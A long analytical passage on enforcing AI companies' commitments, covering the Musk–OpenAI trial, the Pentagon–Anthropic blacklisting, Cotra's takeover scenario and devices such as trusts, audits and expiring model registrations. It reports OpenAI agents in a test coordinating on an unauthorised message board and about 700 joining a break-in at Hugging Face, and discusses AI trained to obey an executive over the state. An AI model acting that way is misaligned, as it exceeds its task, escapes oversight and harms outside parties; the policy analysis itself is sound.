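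Musk also asked California for permission to sue in the state's name. Bonta's office refused, so he had to sue as a donor. When the trial began in Oakland in April 2026, the two sides were still arguing over whether California law allowed him to do so, according to MLex's *Musk, OpenAI file trial briefs on key charitable trust dispute* (2026).

Musk brought two claims to trial, breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment, and accused Microsoft of aiding the breach. Goldman (2026) reports in *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI* that he wanted $150 billion paid into a charitable trust and OpenAI's for-profit structure undone. His damages expert attributed $134 billion of OpenAI's value to his donations, about 3,500 times what he had given.

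On 18 May, after three weeks of testimony and less than two hours of deliberation, the jury found that Musk had sued too late, so it never considered whether OpenAI had broken a promise. The charitable trust claim had a three-year time limit, and Musk had filed the federal case on 5 August 2024. OpenAI's lawyers said the clock had started long before August 2021, because the company had openly created its for-profit arm in 2019. The Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026) reports Musk's reply that the breach was complete only in 2023, when a $10 billion investment by Microsoft led OpenAI to remove its profit caps. But OpenAI's 2025 letter to Bonta says that the capped structure was still in place that May.

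The jury's verdict was advisory, but Gonzalez Rogers adopted it and dismissed the claims, including the one against Microsoft. She said the evidence for the jury's finding was so substantial that she had been "prepared to dismiss on the spot". Her ruling did not decide whether OpenAI ever held Musk's money in trust. OpenAI had argued that the gifts came without conditions and that Musk himself had wanted to control a for-profit version. Musk's evidence included a journal from OpenAI's early years in which Brockman wrote that it would be "morally bankrupt" to start a for-profit and cut Musk out.

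Musk said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit. In late May, Swift (2026) reported in *Following OpenAI win over Musk, doubts remain about antitrust claims* that Musk's lawyers were preparing the appeal and a possible second phase on antitrust claims, which Gonzalez Rogers had put on hold in 2025. No appeal ruling had appeared by early December 2026. Musk's chances look poor, because appeals courts rarely overturn findings about what someone knew and when.

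A time limit had also saved Standard Oil's charter in Ohio, but Standard Oil had kept its trust agreement secret, whereas OpenAI announced its 2019 subsidiary publicly and reported it to California. Time limits are awkward for a commitment like OpenAI's because the company moved away from it in steps. A donor who sued in 2019 would have faced a company that still had a cap on investors' returns, a controlling nonprofit and hardly any profit to divert, but waiting until the money was large risked missing the deadline. Attorneys general are better placed to handle this problem because they can intervene before a transaction closes.

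### Where the chain held

| Commitment | Complaint | Authority | Order | Means | Will |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nonprofit control | Both attorneys general objected | OpenAI did not contest it | Control over directors and safety, less than before | Investors' deadline gave the states leverage | Enough for a compromise |
| Cap on returns | The nonprofit's board consented to its removal | As for nonprofit control | None | Untested | Neither state insisted |
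| Safety before profit | The Foundation or an attorney general can object, if they learn of a breach | Clear | Committee can halt a release | Depends on the company's staff and information | Untested |
| Headquarters in California | California's attorney general can object | Clear | Doubtful, because the clause yields to the mission | Untested | Likely, since the state wants the jobs |
| Duty to donors | Musk sued too late | Disputed | None | Untested | The state declined to lend its name |

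The commitments that lasted were backed by an official who could act before OpenAI changed its structure. Bonta has since shown that he will take the company to court. In November 2026, he sued OpenAI and the Foundation under unfair-competition and nuisance law over a cyberattack by OpenAI's AI agents. He has not yet had to enforce the memorandum.

Supporters of the settlement see a very valuable company backing down before two state officials. In December 2024 OpenAI planned to leave the nonprofit with no control, but ten months later it agreed to the settlement. Not For Private Gain, which had campaigned against the plan, counts 20 concessions in the settlement and calls it "a substantial improvement" on the plan. OpenAI now cites the settlement in its own defence, and at the trial one of its lawyers told jurors that the Foundation works under the oversight of "not 1 but 2 state attorneys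 general" (KTVU, *Live updates*).

Critics compare the result with 2019 and conclude that the company renegotiated its founding terms once it was strong enough. Robert Weissman of Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control "is illusory", because there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business. The events of November 2023 partly support him. The board did try to overrule management then, but most of its members lost their seats within a week.

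2019 is a better starting point than the 2024 plan for judging whether early commitments survive. The plan was only a proposal, and a company that asks for everything can concede a lot and still come out ahead. OpenAI removed the cap, which would have cost its investors most, and kept promises about appointments, meetings and notice that cost them little. The safety rule could cost them a lot, but only if the committee uses it.

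The attorneys general were still able to change the outcome, largely because OpenAI was short of capital. Its investors had made their money conditional on a restructuring that two states could delay. Parliament was similarly able to set conditions on the East India Company in 1773 because the company needed a loan. An AI company that could pay for its computing out of profits could wait through a review of several years, or keep its old structure until there were attorneys general who asked for less.

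## Whether an AI developer could outgrow its government's control

Some researchers think an AI developer able to pay for its own growth might eventually become stronger than its home state. At the end of 2026, no AI developer was close to the size of a large country. The argument that one could overpower its government depends more on how fast AI improves than on how much the companies earn.

### How large the companies are

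In 2000 two American campaigners announced that 51 of the world's 100 largest economies were companies. They had ranked countries by GDP but companies by sales, which overstated the companies' size. The economists Paul De Grauwe and Filip Camerman redid the ranking in 2002 using value added for companies. The number of companies in the top 100 fell to 37, with only two in the top 50.

The same care is needed with AI companies. The table shows how investors value three of them and what the companies say they sell.

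| Company | Value to investors | Sales |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | Over $5 trillion | $216 billion in the year to January 2026 |
| OpenAI | About $1.4 trillion, in the funding it sought in September 2026 | About $2 billion a month in March 2026 |
| Anthropic | Over $2 trillion, the figure its prospectus set out a path to | Over $30 billion a year, at its April 2026 rate |

Nvidia's value added is fairly easy to estimate. After a company has paid other firms for what it uses, the rest of its sales goes to its staff, to wear on its equipment and to profit. Nvidia made an operating profit of about $130 billion that year. It had roughly 42,000 employees, who might have cost $15 billion including the shares they received, and its equipment lost about $3 billion of value. So

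value added ≈ 130 + 15 + 3 = $148 billion.

Nvidia's value added is close to the GDP of Slovakia, a country of 5.4 million people. Its sales are roughly equal to Hungary's GDP, and its stock-market value is roughly equal to Germany's GDP, which is over 30 times Nvidia's value added. According to *Extreme power concentration*, a guide from the career-advice charity 80,000 Hours, no company earns as much as 1% of world output. Nvidia's value added was about 0.13% of world output. It would have to double nearly eight times to equal the GDP of the United States.

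OpenAI and Anthropic are much smaller, because they pay other companies for most of their computing. If Anthropic had sales of $100 billion a year by December 2026 and paid $70 billion of that to suppliers, its value added would be $30 billion, a little less than Iceland's GDP. A developer that spends more on computing than it earns from customers could have negative value added, depending on how much of the spending accountants treat as investment.

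These figures show that AI developers do not currently rival the American state economically. They are less useful for predicting whether one will. A company's value added mostly reflects what it sells, so a developer that kept its best AI for its own use would hardly look larger by this measure.

### Cotra's argument from a short lead

Ajeya Cotra (2026) writes in *Could a company overpower nations?* that people will increasingly need AI to protect themselves from AI, just as the police need cars to catch criminals in cars. Software developers already use it to find and repair security flaws before attackers exploit them. Auditors may need it to spot fraud that is too fast and subtle for people to follow, and armies will need it against other armies' AI. A state that needs AI for protection depends on whoever supplies it.

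A government can currently choose between AI suppliers. Cotra describes ChatGPT and Claude as fairly interchangeable, and says that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have stayed within a few months of one another for the last couple of years. She worries that once AI does most of the work of improving AI, a lead of a few months would put a company much further ahead in what its AI can do than it does now, because better systems would produce still better ones more quickly.

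If capability, on some scale, doubles every *d* months and one company is *m* months ahead, its AI is 2^(m/d) times as capable as its nearest competitor's. The table uses a lead of three months.

| Time for capability to double | Leader's advantage |
|---|---|
| 12 months | 1.2 times |
| 3 months | 2 times |
| 1 month | 8 times |
| Half a month | 64 times |

If the leading company's AI got far enough ahead, other companies' AI would be no defence against it, and people might have to rely "entirely on *Claude* to protect ourselves from Claude". The company could then sell the army and the police AI that it had secretly trained to obey its chief executive rather than the government. Or it could use the AI itself, perhaps to design weapons that threatened the US military. Cotra treats AI systems that pursue their own goals as a separate danger, and her argument about companies holds even if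 the AI does exactly what its owner wants.

She makes the conclusion conditional on a fast takeoff, meaning a rapid rise from roughly human ability to far beyond it. If capability kept doubling once a year, a three-month lead would give nobody much power over a government. Even in a fast takeoff, the leader in this example is only three months ahead. Unless it can hold its competitors back, they will soon have its current capabilities, though by then it will have advanced further. Much therefore depends on what a company could do in three months that its government could not undo. It could probably break into a great many computers. Building enough weapons to face an army would take longer, because even if AI can design the weapons, making them requires new factories, metal and chips.

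The government would also have crude remedies. Data centres are large buildings that use a great deal of electricity, and soldiers can surround them. But officials would have to notice the danger and act before the army or the power grid came to rely on the company's AI. The courts would probably be too slow. When Anthropic challenged the Pentagon in 2026, it waited about half a year for an appeals court to rule, twice as long as the lead in the example.

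### When the government is the company's partner

In *Paths to extreme power concentration*, Stefan Torges (2026) is more worried about heads of government than about companies. He puts the chance that fewer than 25 people end up controlling humanity's future at about 23%. Routes led only by the head of an AI company account for about 8 of those percentage points. He argues that the first obstacle for any such company is its home state, whose officials can both notice its growing power and block it.

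Both numbers are conditional on superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, arriving by the end of this century, and on AI systems reliably doing what the people controlling them intend. Someone who thinks there is a 50% chance that both will happen would halve the numbers, to about 12% and 4%. Torges counts a group as in control only if it can choose the long-run direction of civilisation and nobody can remove it. He excludes cases in which power gradually becomes concentrated in a few hands without anyone seizing it.

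Torges acknowledges that his estimates are rough. They combine his gut feeling with a simple model whose inputs are also gut feelings, and his total adds up the midpoints of wide ranges. For one of the two largest routes, an autocracy that overtakes the democracies in AI, the range is 2% to 10%. He also assumes a 70% chance that some country gains a decisive advantage over the rest of the world. If his 8% includes that 70% as a simple multiplier, it implies roughly an 11% chance that a company's leader would first take control of a country.

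A company can avoid paying a promised share of its profits by making enforcement too burdensome or unattractive for its government, as several companies in earlier chapters did. This takes less power than controlling the future, so on Torges's assumptions 8% is roughly a minimum for the chance that a company escapes enforcement. His reason for keeping the number low also applies better to a coup than to a broken promise. Any government has a strong interest in stopping a company that might overthrow it, but it may not mind if the company fails to pay a global charity.

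The government also may not be able to see what AI developers are doing. NDTV's *Trump Signs Order Giving Government Access To AI Models Before Release* describes a June 2026 order that should help officials learn what a new model can do. But access before release is of limited use if a company never intends to release the model, which is one of the two routes Cotra fears.

The other of Torges's two largest routes is an alliance between a democratic head of government and a leading AI company. The head of government has the lawful power to arrest people and command an army, which the company lacks, but depends on thousands of officials and soldiers who may refuse an improper order. If the company's AI did their jobs, it would not refuse unless somebody had trained it to.

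An alliance of this kind would damage enforcement more than an open quarrel between company and state, which would give the government every reason to investigate and sue the company. The company's allies in government would direct most of the federal prosecutors and agencies that could complain, and courts depend on the same government to carry out their orders. In the inequality for profitable breach, p would fall close to zero even if the company were quite small. R could shrink too, because government contracts would replace customers lost over the broken promise. United Fruit never rivalled the United States, but it benefited from American power in Guatemala because officials in Washington wanted some of the same things.

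State attorneys general, opposition politicians and foreign governments could still object to such an alliance, though most foreign governments would be in a poor position to do so. Torges's point about a company's own government reassures only the few countries where a leading developer is based. Other countries must either hope that Washington or Beijing will restrain the company or be able to manage without its AI.

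### The Pentagon against Anthropic

The most serious conflict so far between the American state and an AI developer was over contract limits the developer wanted to keep. In January 2026 the defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, told the Pentagon to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts. Anthropic had already loosened its terms for national security work, but its contracts still prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. On 24 February Hegseth gave Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, three days to accept the new language, and Anthropic refused on the 26th. These dates come from Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which follows the later court opinion.

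The government did much more than cancel a contract. On 27 February Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using its products and gave those already using them six months to phase them out, according to Xinhua's *U.S. judge rules Pentagon blacklisting of Anthropic unlawful* (2026). In March Hegseth formally named the company a supply-chain risk under two different laws, so Anthropic had to challenge the decision in two courts, which reached opposite conclusions.

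| Measure | Court | Position in late November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Designation under a 2018 law on secure purchasing | Federal appeals court in Washington | Upheld 2–1 on 25 September; Anthropic has asked for a rehearing |
| Designation under another law | Federal trial court in San Francisco | Struck down on 27 August |
| Hegseth's ban on contractors dealing with Anthropic | The same San Francisco court | Blocked |
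| Trump's ban across the government | The same San Francisco court | Blocked |

In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin held that the government had punished Anthropic for protected speech, which the First Amendment forbids. According to a CNN report quoted in *Understand Anthropic vs. Department of War* (CDR Salamander, 2026), she also found that the government had denied the company a hearing it was owed. Her order, which CBS News' *Judge rules Trump administration illegally punished AI firm Anthropic* describes as permanent, did not require the Pentagon to buy anything. *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) interprets the ruling to mean that a customer may reject a supplier's terms, but the government may not use its other powers to punish the supplier for refusing to change them.

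Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority of the Washington appeals court that the Pentagon had good grounds for seeing a security risk. He took seriously the prospect of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and causing a military operation to fail (Reuters, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026). Judge Karen Henderson dissented. Anthropic applied for a rehearing on 13 October (Reuters, *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon’s security risk branding*, 2026). It argued that the decision would expose American companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands, according to Law360's summary of the application (*Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The court had not responded by 20 November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thought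 the full court would probably take the case because it had reversed three major rulings in the government's favour since 2018.

Meanwhile the Pentagon removed Claude from its systems. It had used Claude to analyse intelligence through a platform called Maven (BBC News Mundo, *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic*, 2026). The order of 6 March allowed 180 days for the removal, until early September. That month, officials expected to move all classified work off Anthropic's models by October (Vincent, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, 2026). 정's *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출* (2026) attributes the delay to the number of systems that contained Claude. The Pentagon turned to OpenAI, Google and xAI.

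This is the best evidence available on Cotra's question of dependence. In 2026 the world's most powerful military could replace a leading AI supplier in about seven months, with some inconvenience, because three competitors had models of similar quality and wanted the work. In Cotra's scenario, there are no such competitors. The seven months are also a warning, because the Pentagon needed that long even though the new suppliers were ready and Anthropic was not trying to sabotage the change.

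Anthropic said the designation had cost it billions of dollars in lost business, but it kept both prohibitions. Comparing costs alone would probably not have predicted this, since nobody outside the company could have sued it for giving in. Its managers may have valued the limits themselves, or expected staff and other customers to punish a retreat. Either way, the case is evidence against the assumption that a company drops a promise as soon as it becomes expensive. It is weaker evidence about promises to share wealth, which no government is likely to attack so publicly.

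The Pentagon also has a reasonable case, because a company that can decide which military operations its product will support has some power over the state, and no voter chose its managers. But the Pentagon could have dealt with that risk by buying elsewhere. Lin objected to the attempt to cut Anthropic off from customers who had nothing to do with the dispute. Stead and Hobbs, in *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, call the affair a warning shot, and they treat the concentration of power in either a state or a developer as a danger.

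### The White House accord and state law

Four days after the Washington ruling, Amodei signed the accord on AI safety at the White House. Its "four layers of controls and auditing" include independent oversight by company boards, and it mentions future laws only vaguely. Basu reports that Amodei called it "a start", while David Sacks, a Trump adviser on AI, said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. Trump praised their "tremendous self-policing".

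The accord has since gained deadlines. On 3 December the White House said that the six companies would form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month, as Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. Outsiders can easily check whether a company has hired an auditor. But the companies must hire their auditors a month before the standards are due, and the accord still has no penalty for missing a deadline.

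The federal government could punish a company that ignored the accord by refusing to buy from it. In 2026 it used that power against the signatory that had insisted on a safety limit. A company watching the dispute would learn that keeping a restriction the government dislikes can be expensive, but not whether breaking the accord would be.

States have gone further than the federal government. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents, AI programs that carry out tasks on their own, broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test of their hacking ability. The independent evaluator METR found that about 1,200 agents had communicated on an unauthorised message board and about 700 had joined the attack. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of poor safeguards, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California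 sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (2026). The case had barely begun by early December.

Bonta does not have to show that OpenAI broke a promise, because he relies on duties that everyone owes under general law. He therefore avoids the argument over who may sue over a broken promise, which took up much of Musk's case. The size of any penalty is less certain. California's unfair-competition law allows up to $2,500 for each violation, so if a judge counted each of the 700 agents once, OpenAI would owe up to $1.75 million. A judge could count more violations, but an appeals court might overturn the penalty, as one did with Landis's fine on Standard Oil. An order to change how OpenAI tests its agents could cost the company much more than the fine and would do more for public safety.

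New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, requires large developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents within 72 hours. It applies to companies with annual revenue above $500 million. The maximum fine is $1 million for a first violation, which is 0.2% of that revenue threshold, and $3 million for a later one. OpenAI took in $1 million about every 22 minutes at its March 2026 rate of sales. California's AI safety law, SB 53, also caps fines at $1 million per violation. The European Union's AI Act instead allows fines on developers of general-purpose models of up to 3% of worldwide turnover, which would be $720 million for a company selling $24 billion a year.

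The New York fine fits into the inequality for profitable breach. Take an even chance of enforcement and no loss of reputation, and measure everything in millions of dollars. A company performs only if

K ≤ 0.5 × (K + 1), which means K ≤ 1.

On those terms, the fine is enough to make a company comply with a duty that costs up to $1 million. Writing and publishing a safety plan may well cost less than that. Reporting an incident takes little paperwork, but it could lead to a lawsuit like Bonta's, which would make K far larger than the fine. The companies with the most to hide would therefore have the strongest reason not to report. If New York can only fine them, it will have to rely on employees and outsiders to raise the chance of discovery.

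### Whether states would take over a developer first

Linch, a reader commenting on Cotra's essay, thought a company was much more likely to come under its government's control than to overpower the government. Linch expected partial or full nationalisation, with the executive branch deciding what values the most advanced AI follows and when companies may release it.

American history offers some support. The federal government took over the railroads in December 1917, during the First World War, and ran them until 1920. It has also gained influence over companies by milder means, such as acquiring about a tenth of the chipmaker Intel in 2025. During the talks with Anthropic in February 2026, Hegseth reportedly threatened to use the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the President direct private industry for national defence. If officials will make that threat over two contract clauses,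 they would presumably go further against a company building its own means of defeating the army.

Nationalisation would not be simple, though. When President Truman seized the steel mills in 1952 to prevent a strike during the Korean War, the Supreme Court ruled that he needed authority from Congress. The Constitution also requires fair compensation. At a valuation of $1.4 trillion, OpenAI would cost about 27% of a year's federal revenue. Congress could borrow the money but would surely argue about it. Staff might also leave, and in November 2023 their threat to do so was enough to get Altman reinstated. That obstacle would weaken in the situation Cotra describes, because a government that seized AI capable of doing its own research would need fewer of the people who built it.

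Whether the government would nationalise an AI developer depends heavily on how the company behaves. Officials would have both a reason and a public excuse to take over a developer that openly defied Washington, but they would gain little from an expensive purchase of one that supplied the army, accepted the government's terms and shared its best models. The possibility of nationalisation therefore probably discourages a developer from becoming its government's rival and encourages it to become a partner. Under such a partnership, nobody with power has much reason to enforce the developer's other promises.

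Timing is another weakness in the prediction. Parliament took nineteen years to gain real control over the East India Company's decisions after the Company began collecting Bengal's taxes, even though its growth and debts were visible. In a fast takeoff, officials might have a few months, and the most important evidence would be on the AI developer's own computers. They are more likely to act in time if the takeoff is slow, but then competitors would also have time to catch up and the case for nationalising would be weaker.

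Even if a government succeeded in taking over an AI developer, the people to whom the company had made promises might not benefit. The developer's profits would go to its home state's treasury, so a distributor collecting a windfall for all of humanity would have to claim them from that government. When the Crown took over India in 1858, it inherited the East India Company's immunities, and creditors had no more success with claims against the new Secretary of State. American law allows some claims over contracts with the federal government, but Congress decides which ones. Few voters would support a foreign charity asking Congress to give away trillions of dollars.

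## Ways to put enforcement beyond a firm's reach

A company as strong as its government would be in much the same position as a king, because nobody above it could make it keep a promise. Some kings have still been bound by their promises, and modern governments obey constitutions and treaties that no police force could enforce against them.

### How the English crown became a reliable debtor

In 1617 James I borrowed almost £100,000 in London for one year at 10% interest. At the end of the year he paid the interest, refused to return the principal and demanded that the lenders renew the loan. They waited until 1628 for their money. The courts offered little protection, because early Stuart kings dismissed chief justices who ruled against them.

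North and Weingast (1989), in *Constitutions and Commitment*, argue that the Glorious Revolution of 1688, in which Parliament replaced James II with William and Mary, made the crown's promises believable. The crown now needed the consent of Parliament, which represented the country's wealth holders, to raise taxes or change the terms of a loan, and the crown could no longer dismiss judges at will. Parliament earmarked new taxes to pay the interest on each long-term loan. The Bank of England, founded in 1694, handled the government's loans and could not have kept lending to a king who stopped paying interest. William accepted these limits partly because Parliament gave him enough revenue to fight France and partly because it had already removed two kings.

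Government debt grew from about £1 million in 1688 to nearly £17 million in 1697, and interest on new long-term loans fell from 14% in 1693 to 3% in 1731. But Sussman and Yafeh (2006), in *Institutional Reforms, Financial Development and Sovereign Debt*, found that British rates stayed high and volatile for four decades after the Glorious Revolution and moved with Dutch rates. Britain also borrowed no more cheaply than European countries that protected property less. *Was the Glorious Revolution a Constitutional Watershed?* (2012) defends the revolution's importance but credits different reforms. The critics' figures suggest that lenders took a generation to trust the new arrangements fully. They don't show that the crown resumed cheating its lenders, and the amount it could borrow rose very quickly.

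Two conditions helped to bind the crown, and a rich AI developer might not meet either. The Stuarts had no standing army, and North and Weingast think the crown would probably have won if they had had one. The crown also had to keep borrowing. Medieval rulers mostly repaid their lenders, but some stopped when they found a better source of funds. Edward I, for example, confiscated the wealth of England's Jews once Italian merchants were operating on a larger scale. A developer that no longer needed investors would be just as free to break its promises.

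### Pledging something of value

Someone whose word is not enough can hand over something valuable and agree to lose it if they break their promise. Economists call this a hostage, and Oliver Williamson applied the idea to business contracts in 1983. In *Commitments by Hostage Posting*, Raub (2009) uses a simple game to show that a hostage works only if it is worth more to the promisor than the gain from breaking the promise.

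In the inequality for profitable breach, a pledge acts like a penalty that somebody has already collected. If a firm would certainly forfeit a pledge worth H, it performs when

K ≤ pK + H + R.

If K is 1,000, p is 0.01 and R is zero, the pledge must be worth at least 990, while a court-imposed penalty would have to be at least 99,000.

A young company can pledge shares, whose value rises with its success, even though it cannot pledge hundreds of billions of dollars against a windfall it may never earn.

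The holder also has to be willing to keep or destroy the pledge. In twelfth-century England, King Stephen took John Marshal's young son William as a hostage to guarantee that John would surrender a castle, but John prepared for a siege instead. When Stephen threatened to kill the boy, John replied that he had the hammer and anvil to make more sons. Stephen could not bring himself to do it. Friedman, in *The Hostage Problem*, blames Stephen for overestimating what William was worth to his father. Stephen also made the mistake of taking a hostage he was unwilling to kill. A government that held a developer's data centres as a pledge could make the same mistake if it needed them too much to switch them off.

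Raub notes that Williamson distinguished what a pledge is worth to the giver from what it is worth to the holder. A holder who values the pledge highly may provoke a breach to keep it. A pledge that is worthless to the holder avoids that danger, but it compensates nobody if the giver breaks the promise.

### Why governments obey law that nobody can enforce

James Madison, one of the main designers of the US Constitution, dismissed written limits on government as "parchment barriers" that a determined majority would ignore. *Law for States* (Goldsmith and Levinson 2009) points out that American courts control neither the army nor the budget. Constitutional law therefore has the same weakness as international law, yet governments mostly comply with both.

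The law often requires only what a government is willing to do anyway. Many states that joined the treaty banning landmines had no interest in using them. A government may also obey because it expects the same treatment in return, as when a party in power leaves its opponents free to speak because it will one day be in opposition. Or it may value a settled set of rules more than victory in one dispute, which could explain why popular presidents leave after two terms. On all these accounts, law restrains powerful people only to the extent that they gain more from it than they lose. Goldsmith and Levinson add that officials can come to value a law for its own sake.

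A large company's patents, contracts and shares have value only because courts recognise them, so the company has good reason not to undermine the courts. But it can honour thousands of other contracts while breaking one with humanity at large, which has no way to retaliate. Madison proposed giving officials in each branch of government a personal interest in resisting the other branches. A similar safeguard for a company's promise would give somebody powerful a stake in seeing it kept.

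### Seven devices and their use in 2026

| Device | Position in December 2026 | Link it mainly strengthens |
|---|---|---|
| Money or shares held by an independent trust | In use, but often with close ties to the company | Complaint and means |
| Shares for the beneficiaries themselves | Promised by Elon Musk | Complaint and will |
| Rights to sue in several countries | Common in business contracts; no AI developer is known to have given them to the public | Authority and means |
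| Permissions that lapse unless renewed | In use in other industries; proposed for AI models | Will |
| Outside audit | Routine for company accounts; starting for AI safety | Complaint |
| Public ownership stakes | In use at Intel; proposed for AI developers | Means |
| AI trained to obey the law over its owner | Proposed | Means |

### Money or shares handed over in advance

A company can transfer money or shares to trustees, who hold them for a stated purpose. Because the company has already handed over the assets, the trustees do not need a court order to collect them, and they can afford lawyers if the company tries to take them back.

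The OpenAI Foundation's stake is the largest example among AI developers, though most of the foundation's directors also sit on the company's board. Anthropic's planned fund is not independent because Anthropic will own it. In 2023 Anthropic gave a trust with no financial stake in the company the power to choose some of the company's directors, but under terms that let a large enough majority of shareholders change that power without the trustees' consent.

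A powerful firm could offer the trustees jobs, fill vacancies with its friends or lobby for a law that changes the trust's purpose. It could also move its best business into another company and leave the trust with shares in an empty one. Trustees can protect themselves by selling their shares and investing the money elsewhere, but then they give up their part of any windfall.

### A promise of profits against a gift of shares

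Suppose investors value a company at $1 trillion because it has a one-in-five chance of becoming worth $5 trillion in today's money and will otherwise be worth nothing. The company could promise 10% of its future profits to the public, or it could give a trust 10% of its shares today. If everyone expects courts to remain able to enforce either commitment, each is worth $100 billion on average. The trust could also sell half its shares immediately for $50 billion and invest the money elsewhere.

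The next table shows what each arrangement yields, in billions of dollars, if the company succeeds. The figures for weakened courts are averages, based on an assumed 30% chance that the courts enforce the promise and an assumed 80% chance that they protect the trust's shares.

| What happens | Promise of 10% of profits | 10% of shares, all kept | 10% of shares, half sold early |
|---|---|---|---|
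| Courts hold | 500 | 500 | 300 |
| Courts weaken | 150 | 400 | 250 |
| Courts weaken and the firm doubles its shares | 150 | 200 | 150 |
| Firm ignores creditors and shareholders | 0 | 0 | 50 |

Both percentages are guesses, but there is a reason to put the second one higher. The company can break a promise to the public by doing nothing, but to deprive the trust it has to cancel the trust's shares or pay dividends to every shareholder except the trust. Its other shareholders would then wonder whether it might do the same to them.

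Selling new shares at full price does not hurt the trust, which then owns a smaller percentage of a richer company. In the third row, the company gives the new shares to insiders free, which cuts the trust's stake from 10% to 5%. If the company gave away more than five new shares for every three old ones, the trust would do worse than with the promise. A right to veto such giveaways would help as long as courts enforced it.

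One advantage of the promise is that issuing new shares does not dilute it, because the company's profits stay the same. If courts enforced contracts reliably but did little to protect shareholders, doubling the number of shares would leave the promise worth $500 billion and the trust's stake worth $250 billion. The early sale is the only arrangement that pays anything if the company ignores both its contracts and its shareholders, and it pays the same $50 billion if the company fails.

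Owners who expect weak courts will find the promise much cheaper than the gift of shares. With a one-in-five chance of success, the promise costs them an average of $30 billion, compared with $80 billion for the gift. A company that refuses to transfer shares but happily promises the same percentage of its profits may therefore expect to escape the promise. It may also find $100 billion too much to give away before it has earned a windfall, since a transfer of shares lacks the low present cost that made the Windfall Clause easy to sign.

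### Shares for the beneficiaries themselves

A company can give shares directly to the people it wants to benefit. Shareholders can sue in their own names, and if millions of voters hold the shares, politicians have a reason to protect them. England's lenders had similar protection because Parliament represented people like them. O'Keefe and colleagues suggested giving a stake to the Windfall Clause's distributors, but spreading shares across the public would create more political support.

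Ownership spread so thinly would also be harder to defend in court, because someone with a single share has little reason to pay for a lawsuit, as with the consumers in Stigler's account of the oil quotas. The company could issue shares without votes or buy shares back before their value became clear. In 1992 Russia began giving its citizens vouchers for shares in state companies, and many people sold theirs cheaply to buyers who went on to control the companies. A ban on early sales would slow such buyouts, though poor holders might then go without money they needed.

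### Rights to sue in several countries

If the same promise is enforceable in several countries, the company has to defeat it in all of them. Suppose each of n countries has a chance q of enforcing it, independently of the others. The chance that at least one does is

1 − (1 − q)ⁿ.

With q at 0.1 and ten countries, the chance of at least one success is about 65%. But a court can usually seize only assets in its own country, so one success may recover only a small part of the debt. The chances are also not really independent, since a home state that backs the company can pressure all the other governments.

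The pollution case against the oil company Chevron shows how hard it can be to collect a judgment abroad. An Ecuadorian court ruled against Chevron in 2011, and a higher court later set the damages at $9.5 billion. Chevron had almost nothing in Ecuador to seize, so the plaintiffs tried and failed to collect in Canada, Brazil and Argentina. In 2014 a US judge found that their American lawyer had obtained the judgment by fraud, so the case is a poor guide to how an honest claim would fare. But the Canadian courts rejected the plaintiffs' claim because Chevron's Canadian subsidiary was a separate company that did not owe the money.

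A contract could avoid that problem by requiring each foreign subsidiary to guarantee the debt from the start, but the company could still keep few assets in those subsidiaries. X, for example, had little property in Brazil to seize, and it complied only after the country blocked its service.

### Permissions that lapse unless renewed

A fine requires an official to act against the company. When a permission expires, the company has to stop unless an official renews it, so a timid or distracted government no longer helps the company.

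*Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance* (Hadfield, 2026) describes a register of advanced AI models that could support such a rule. Developers would tell the government confidentially how they had trained and tested each model and what risks they knew of. Business customers would face penalties for using an unregistered model, much as employers do for hiring people without permission to work. If the government suspended a model's registration, customers would have to stop using it, and their software might check the registration before each use. Hadfield calls this an "off-switch". If registrations also had expiry dates, customers would have to stop using a model unless its registration was renewed.

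Customers can police only the models that a company sells. Hadfield leaves open whether the check should cover use inside a business. Cotra suggests requiring AI companies to offer outsiders any model they use internally, so that no company could keep a much stronger one for itself. This would also put dangerous abilities on sale unless the law allowed exceptions, which companies would push to widen.

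Permissions that expire constrain a firm least when the government depends on its service. The East India Company's charter gave Parliament regular chances to bargain, but ending the monopoly meant repaying the Company's loans to the government. A government whose tax system ran on one developer's AI would probably renew the developer's permission every time.

### Outside audit

An auditor can discover a breach that nobody outside the company would otherwise notice. This matters most for promises about safety or profits, where the evidence is on the company's own computers. An auditor cannot order the company to comply, so the value of an audit depends on somebody else, such as a court, acting on the findings.

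Audits are usually weak because the company chooses and pays its auditor. Esther Duflo and colleagues tested a remedy in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories had been hiring their own pollution auditors. For a randomly chosen group of factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the legal limit, and the factories cut their pollution.

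The companies that signed the White House accord are hiring their own auditors, as Gujarat's factories did. Assigning auditors centrally would be better, but a developer could still hide a model or overwhelm the auditor with information. Few people understand the most advanced systems, and many of them work for the developers or hope to.

### Public ownership stakes

A government that owns part of a developer receives a share of the profits without having to prove a breach, and it can use tax inspectors and police if the company withholds the money. The US government already owns a stake in Intel, and OpenAI's proposed public wealth fund would extend the idea to AI.

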